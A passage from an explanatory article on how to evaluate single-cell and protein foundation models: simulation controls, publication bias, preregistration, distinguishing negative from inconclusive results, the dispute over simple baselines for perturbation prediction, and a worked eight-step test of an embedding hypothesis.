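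The method passes two controls at the 5% level and fails the third completely. The third control is strict because its false targets also respond strongly. The number of edges per gene hardly matters, so shuffling the "direct" labels among the annotated genes would test nearly the same thing.

The example also shows a weakness in the third control. Recall@2 ignores the order of the two listed genes, so a method that always put the real target first would score 1.00 on the same 42 networks and fail the control too. Recall@20 has the same problem with six annotated genes, because any method that ranks all six in its top 20 has perfect recall on every network, however well it separates direct targets from indirect ones.

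The sparse test may also lack power. It covers 768 pairs (128 perturbations with six genes each), and a rewired network would place only about 60 of its 1,280 edges among them. If recall on the rewired networks were typically 0.5, a score would need a recall of about 0.6 to beat 95% of them. The negative result is good evidence that beating the first two controls is not enough, but weaker evidence that attribution can't identify direct targets. Gene relevance beat the rewired networks in the test with full knowledge, which used many more edges and a measure that takes the whole ranking into account. Ranking only the six annotated genes against each other would be a fairer sparse test.

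### What the simulation can and can't stand in for

As a positive control, the simulation shows that gene relevance and average precision can together detect a known network, at least weakly. Kendiukhov's preprint of the attention study lacked this kind of check, in which the direct targets of the perturbations are certain. Scoring the simulation-trained scGPT's attention weights on the same simulated cells would show whether they recover the edges and whether they add information beyond correlation. The public version of scGPT is a different case, because the model tested here shares only its architecture and was never trained on real cells.

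The simulated cells are also simpler than real ones because the simulated system is linear. Doubling a perturbation exactly doubles its effect, and perturbing two genes together produces the sum of their separate effects. Real genes can saturate, or respond only when two regulators are active together, and Lorch and colleagues note that the effects of combined perturbations often deviate from that sum. A stable linear system also settles around a single average state, so it can't represent a cell that could take either of two fates under the same conditions.

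Leaving out nonlinear regulation may not be the most serious simplification when testing methods for finding edges. In *When Does Gene Regulatory Network Inference Break?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 25 genes and introduced one difficulty at a time, such as missing counts or hidden confounders. On clean data, the best causal methods reached an area under the precision–recall curve above 0.94. With heavy dropout, plain correlation beat all of them. With hidden confounders, all the methods performed more similarly. Performance deteriorated in much the same way when the experiments were repeated with nonlinear regulation.

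The simulation by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues gives the model the expression of every gene, including all the regulators. Its network is unusually dense, with about 8% of all possible edges present, compared with 1.3% in the K562 binding network used by *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs*. The edges are also spread unusually evenly, and no gene has far more targets than the rest, whereas some transcription factors in TRRUST do. A more demanding simulation would include such hubs, hide some regulators from the model, and reveal more edges for the genes that researchers study most.

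## Planning a screen and reporting its failures

Readers know that attribution failed the strictest control in the simulation only because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues reported it. Omitting failures misleads readers more in a screen of many hypotheses. Suppose 14 of 141 hypotheses are true, each test has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect (its power), and the significance threshold is 0.05. The screen would produce about 11 true positives (0.8 × 14) and 6 false positives (0.05 × 127). A researcher who published only the positives would present 17 findings, about a third of them false.

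The reader cannot estimate that third from the 17 findings alone, because testing 21 true hypotheses would also give about 17 positives, and so would testing 340 false ones. The reader needs the number of failures to tell these cases apart.

Power matters too, and it affects the negatives as well as the positives:

| Power | True positives | False positives | Positives that are false | Negatives that are wrong |
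|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11 | 6 | 36% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 6 | 69% | 8% |

Each hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true before it is tested. Failing a test with a power of 0.2 lowers that chance only to 8%, so the failure is almost no evidence against the hypothesis.

### Missing failures in machine learning

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. It found statistical and anecdotal evidence that researchers leave negative results unpublished or present them as positive. *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024), a thesis that includes the same review, adds that the share of positive results was unusually high compared with other sciences. Many of those positive results came from comparisons with weak baselines, so the published results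 were too favourable.

Reported accuracy tends to fall as the sample grows, which is another sign that failures are missing from the literature. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) attributes this pattern to overfitting and publication bias. Suppose a method is right 70% of the time and journals accept only results of 76% or better. About one in five studies with 50 test cases will reach 76% by luck, but almost none with 5,000 will. The published small studies then look better than the large ones. Larger datasets can also be more varied and therefore harder, so the pattern alone doesn't prove publication bias.

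Journals share the responsibility with researchers. According to *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019), researchers who have a positive result may leave out the negative ones for fear that these would make the work look less valuable. Researchers also have few places to publish failures. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) names a workshop at the NeurIPS conference and a journal for negative results that has seen little activity.

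Psychology faced a similar problem when many published findings failed to replicate. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts, psychologists responded with larger samples, corrections for multiple tests, and preregistration, in which researchers file their hypothesis and analysis plan before they see the results. In a registered report, a journal also agrees, before the results are known, to publish the study. The plan has to include the analysis because the same dataset and question can yield different results, as they did for different research groups in brain imaging.

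Preregistration is still rare for biological foundation models, but Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026) used it in *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* to test whether a model's embeddings help predict how strongly a knockdown changes a cell's gene expression. Before looking at the test data, they decided that a strong result would require Geneformer to beat a baseline built from plain expression data by at least 0.02 in R² (the share of variance explained), both on average and in at least four of five training runs.

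In K562 cells, Geneformer scored 0.794 and the baseline 0.765, an average gain of 0.029 (95% interval 0.017 to 0.044), but only three of the five runs passed. Without the fixed rule, this gain could easily have been reported as a success. In RPE1 cells the gain was only 0.005. scGPT and a third model, UCE, scored below the baseline in both cell lines. Shoeibi and Yousefi preregistered the rule only for Geneformer, however, and applied it to the other two models later.

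A rule fixed in advance can still be a poor one. All three models were judged a "partial replication", which mainly required beating random numbers of the same dimension and scoring at least 0.02 away from a shuffled copy of the model's own embeddings. The random numbers were easy to beat. Every prediction started from four summary measures of the size of the expression change, which alone scored 0.727 in RPE1 cells, and adding random numbers lowered the score to 0.659. In K562 cells, UCE received "partial replication" even though it scored 0.079 below the expression baseline.

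### Negative or inconclusive

A high p-value doesn't show that an effect is absent. To support a negative result, a researcher first states the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest one that would matter in practice, and then checks whether the data rule it out. Suppose that a gain of 0.01 in AUROC is the least that would make attention weights worth using:

| 95% interval for the gain | Conclusion |
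|---|---|
| 0.012 to 0.030 | Positive |
| 0.002 to 0.030 | Above zero, but perhaps too small to matter |
| −0.001 to 0.000 | Negative |
| −0.020 to 0.030 | Inconclusive |

Kendiukhov found the third interval when he added attention to the gene-level properties. If the gain varies between knockdowns with a standard deviation of 0.05, an average over 25 knockdowns has an interval of about ±0.02, which is too wide to rule out a gain of 0.01. With 400 knockdowns, the interval is ±0.005.

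The same study contains an inconclusive result. In T cells, Kendiukhov found no difference between attention and correlation (p = 0.81), but he had only seven knockdowns. For a paired comparison, the smallest difference that a test detects with 80% power is roughly

d = 2.8 / √n

where *d* is the mean difference divided by its standard deviation across *n* knockdowns. With 1,251 knockdowns in RPE1 cells this gives 0.079, the value Kendiukhov reports. With seven it gives 1.06, and slightly more after a correction for such a small sample. The difference he found in RPE1 was 0.47, so the T-cell test would probably have missed a difference of the same size.

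A negative result needs a positive control as well as a narrow interval, because the interval can be narrow even when the method can't detect the effect. Preferably, the control has a known effect about as weak as the one in question, with the confounders still present.

A negative result needs proof that the intervention took effect. A researcher can check whether a knockdown lowered the expression of its target gene, or whether an ablation in a network changed the quantities used to compute the later score. Even then, another part of the network may compensate for the ablated one, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the "hydra effect". An ablation that leaves the score unchanged can therefore show that a part is dispensable, but not that the network does not use it.

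### What else can produce a failure

Incomplete annotations can hide a real effect, as Kendiukhov acknowledges for the 141-hypothesis screen. A test with few recorded edges has a wider null distribution, so researchers should report how many annotated cases each test had.

Annotations can also measure something other than the property being tested. Kendiukhov found that gene communities in scGPT's embeddings did not follow DoRothEA's confidence grades, and concluded that the model encodes whether genes interact but not how strongly. But the grades, like STRING's scores, rate the evidence for an interaction, so the failure is only weak evidence about whether the model encodes interaction strength.

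Another failed hypothesis was that the local complexity of the embedding predicts regulation in new data. R² fell by 10.7, which means that the squared error grew by more than ten times the total variance of the test data. Kendiukhov suspects overfitting. If he is right, the regression itself failed, and the result is inconclusive about the embedding.

Null models can also be too strict. Even a perfect ring, for example, can fail the rewiring test. A researcher can find such problems by planting an artificial effect of known size in the data and checking whether the test detects it. If the test misses the planted effect, its failure to detect a real one is weak evidence that the effect is absent.

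These objections are a reason to publish failures in enough detail that others can dispute them. One example is the dispute over baselines for single-cell models.

### Simple baselines in 2025

Besides testing whether embeddings sort cells by type, Kedzierska and colleagues tested whether they remove batch effects, which are differences caused by measuring cells in different laboratories or with different techniques. Selecting the 2,000 most variable genes gave the best batch scores on every dataset. In Geneformer's embeddings, batch effects accounted for a larger share of the variance than in the original data. More training data didn't always help, since scGPT trained on 33 million cells did slightly worse than a version trained on 10.3 million blood and bone marrow cells, even for other tissues.

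Kedzierska and colleagues fitted two of the competing methods, scVI and Harmony, to each test dataset, which gave those methods an advantage. They argue that biologists would use the methods this way. Chen and colleagues later reported that the larger, second-generation Geneformer, without further training, sorted cells by type better than the original expression data did. The two results don't contradict each other, because Kedzierska and colleagues had tested an older version with six layers.

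Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, examined a task closer to the models' advertised purpose. They used K562 cells in which CRISPR had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. Seven deep-learning models, including scGPT and Geneformer, trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted expression for the other half. The additive baseline simply adds the two single effects:

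predicted = (A alone) + (B alone) − (control)

If a gene's log expression is 5.0 in control cells, 6.0 with A and 5.5 with B, the baseline predicts 6.5 with both. All seven models had clearly larger errors than the baseline.

The additive baseline can't predict interactions, where the pair's effect differs from the sum of the single effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues therefore compared the models with a baseline that always predicts no change, and none of the models found interactions better than this baseline did. This baseline does well because its prediction differs most from the sum when the single effects are large, and in most of the recorded interactions the pair did less than the sum. It therefore finds likely interactions from the size of the single effects alone.

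For single genes absent from training, no deep-learning model consistently beat the average over all training perturbations. A linear model did better when it used information from a perturbation experiment in another cell line, but pretraining on ordinary cells helped little.

This negative result is credible for several reasons. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated the test on pairs with five random splits and asked the models' developers to review the code. They left out a correction from one model's developers because it made that model's score worse. For UCE and scBERT, they supplied the true expression of the perturbed genes, which could only help those models. They also found that the linear baseline in scGPT's original evaluation seems to have predicted no change for every unseen perturbation, which made it easy to beat. However, they used only four datasets, all from cancer cell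 lines, and didn't remove perturbations that may have failed.

### The replies about metrics

Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, argued that the average looks good because of how researchers measure success. One common score is the correlation between predicted and measured changes from control cells. If all perturbations share part of their response, such as a stress reaction, the average captures that part. When the shared and specific parts are unrelated, the average's correlation is

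r = √(V_shared / (V_shared + V_specific))

where V is the variance across genes. If the shared part has three times the variance of the specific part, the average scores 0.87 without predicting anything about the individual perturbation.

Squared error has a different weakness. Because most genes don't respond, small errors on them can add up to as much as missing every real change. Suppose 20 of 1,000 genes change by 0.7. Predicting no change gives a total squared error of 20 × 0.7² = 9.8. A model that predicts all 20 changes exactly but is off by 0.1 on each of the other 980 genes has the same total error, 980 × 0.1² = 9.8.

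Viñas Torné and colleagues (2025) found in *Systema* that simple averages matched scGPT and two other models across ten datasets. To address the shared response, they measured each perturbation against the average perturbation instead of the control. Miller and colleagues (2025) tested the metrics in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. A good metric should give clearly different scores to an uninformative prediction and a positive control, which stands in for an excellent prediction. By this standard, squared error and correlation with the change from control often did poorly. On the better metrics, deep-learning models beat the average and the linear baselines across 14 datasets.

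Choosing metrics by how well they separate known controls is better than choosing them because a favoured model wins. But the argument is weaker against the additive baseline, which uses information about the particular genes. Miller and colleagues report that deep learning outperformed this baseline only in some cases.

In their talk *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) discussed these proposals and listed a drawback for every metric. Measuring against the average perturbation removes the shared response but leaves it unclear what a good baseline would be. Scoring only the genes that changed most focuses on the relevant ones but doesn't penalize a model for predicting false changes in the other genes. They suggested also predicting outcomes such as cell growth or immune cell exhaustion.

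### Where the dispute stood in 2026

*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) reports an error in how these models are evaluated. Many models predict one expression profile per perturbation. The evaluation software copies that profile to match the number of measured cells, then tests the copies against control cells as if each were a separate observation.

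Suppose the predicted value for a gene is higher than the values in 60 of 100 control cells. Treated as a single observation, the prediction has a standard score of 0.34 and a p-value of about 0.73. Counting 100 copies of it as separate observations raises the score to 2.61 and lowers the p-value to 0.009, although the copies add no information. Across 621 million pairs of perturbation and gene, 67% of the predicted changes were "significant". When Panagopoulos and colleagues increased the number of genes in one affected metric from 50 to the maximum, the winning method changed in 87% of comparisons.

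Scoring only small sets of genes avoided most of the problem. With that scoring, a random forest (a combination of decision trees) using Gene Ontology labels performed best overall among eight methods. A random forest using embeddings from scFoundation, a single-cell foundation model, came second. Pretrained embeddings can therefore be useful, but existing annotations were slightly more useful here.

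*Where Simple Baselines Fail* (2026) divides the perturbations by difficulty. Baselines nearly solved about 40% of the evaluations, while 30% remained resistant to them. On the resistant ones, scGPT and two other deep-learning models were better at predicting which genes respond and in which direction, but no better at predicting how strongly. This may explain why the models' strengths don't show up in average scores. Part of the advantage could come from how the cases were selected, because any predictor whose errors differ from the baseline's will look good where the baseline does badly. A fair check would also test the baselines on the cases where the deep models do worst.

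Other results that year also favoured simple methods. Zelezniak (2026), in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, built a linear model that splits each response into a shared and a specific part. It predicted responses in new cell lines better than existing methods that use no outside biological knowledge. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) offers a reason that baselines do so well against one design. In the module that turns cell embeddings into predictions, the first attention layer adds nearly the same vector to every control cell for a given perturbation. Accuracy then depends on how similar the new response is to responses in the training data, and a simple baseline can use that similarity too. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that no architecture performed best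 across all datasets and metrics, and that models that organise cell types well aren't necessarily good at predicting perturbations.

In December, Google DeepMind released CellGemma, a model that did beat the average. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) compared it with eight other methods in 32 settings. CellGemma recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for the average and 31% for the best earlier model with similarly broad coverage. For knockdowns of unseen genes, the correlation between its predictions and the measured changes was 0.45 in K562 cells, compared with 0.34 for the average, and 0.60 in RPE1 cells, compared with 0.56. The 2025 finding held for the earlier broad models but not for CellGemma.

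CellGemma also shows how the published failures changed practice. Wang and colleagues trained it to predict how a response deviates from the average, so the baseline that outperformed earlier models became part of the training target. Evaluation has also changed. *Signal, Bounds, and Baselines*, a 2026 proposal for standards, makes baselines one of its three principles. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* still considers the wider dispute open and recommends choosing metrics for the intended application.

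### Eight steps for a ring of enzymes

Suppose a researcher plots protein embeddings from ESM-2 and thinks that enzymes lie on a ring. The following procedure would test this claim.

1. Write down the claim and what would refute it. The plot suggested the idea, so the test needs other proteins. The researcher specifies the small version of ESM-2, layer 4, and the averaged vectors of 300 enzymes and 300 other proteins. The measure is the lifetime of the longest loop divided by the median distance between proteins. The smallest difference of interest between enzymes and other proteins is 0.05. If the 95% interval for the difference lies entirely below 0.05, the claim fails.

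2. List the cheapest explanations. Enzymes may differ from other proteins in length or in how often they contain each amino acid. Families of related proteins could also produce a loop, for instance if four tight families lie at the corners of a square. To exclude this, the researcher takes only one protein from each family.

3. Choose a null model for each remaining explanation:

| Cheaper explanation | Null model | If the loop is equally strong under the null |
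|---|---|---|
| Length and amino acid content | Shuffle the amino acids within each protein and rerun ESM-2 | These two properties are enough |
| An ordinary correlated cloud | Draw random points with the same variances and correlations | The test hasn't found a ring |
| Something common to all proteins | Randomly reassign the labels "enzyme" and "other" | The ring isn't specific to enzymes |
| The architecture | Give ESM-2 random weights | Training didn't create the ring |

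4. Run simple baselines first. The researcher describes each protein by its length and its 20 amino acid frequencies, puts these on a common scale, and looks for the loop there. This takes minutes, and if the ring appears, ESM-2 isn't needed to explain it. The random network must be the same size as the real one, because larger protein models can capture useful information by chance, as Rosenfield, Lu and colleagues, in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of foundation models in single-cell biology*, warn. At this stage the researcher also plants artificial rings of different sizes among the non-enzymes, to find the smallest one that the method detects in 80% of trials.

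5. Reserve data that no iteration touches. Proteins from archaea, a group of single-celled organisms, would be suitable if their families don't also occur in the exploratory data. Shoeibi and Yousefi published a digital fingerprint of their data split, which lets anyone verify that it hasn't changed. The reserved proteins are new to the researcher but perhaps not to ESM-2, which may have seen them in training. Kedzierska and colleagues propose a stricter solution, in which the field sets aside datasets that nobody may use for pretraining.

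6. Correct for everything tried. Six layers, three distance measures and four numbers of principal components make 72 combinations. A Bonferroni correction would require p ≤ 0.00069, and therefore at least 1,439 scrambled copies. The researcher can instead search all 72 combinations in each of 999 scrambled copies and compare the best real score with the best scrambled ones. Other shapes that the researcher tried before the ring count as well. The reserved data need no such correction if the researcher runs only the one test fixed in advance.

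7. Test use as well as presence. The researcher removes the plane of the ring from the vector of every amino acid at layer 4, then measures how much worse ESM-2 predicts masked amino acids in enzymes. Removing other planes with the same variance gives the comparison. The researcher also checks that later layers don't restore the ring, since otherwise the ablation would not have removed the information.

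8. Publish the full log. It should list every attempt with its settings, effect size, interval, result under each null, and a verdict of positive, negative or inconclusive. A log of this kind would have shown exactly which of the 141 hypotheses survived the strict audit. It should include individual predictions too. Shoeibi and Yousefi saved only summary scores for scGPT and UCE, so they could not calculate intervals for those models without using the test data again.

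Suppose the loop is 0.01 longer in the reserved enzymes than in the other proteins, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.07. The interval includes both zero and 0.05, so the researcher should log the result as inconclusive. Cutting the interval to a third of its width would take roughly nine times as many protein families. If the difference stayed at 0.01, the new interval would run from −0.01 to 0.03, and the researcher could reject the claim because the whole interval is below 0.05.
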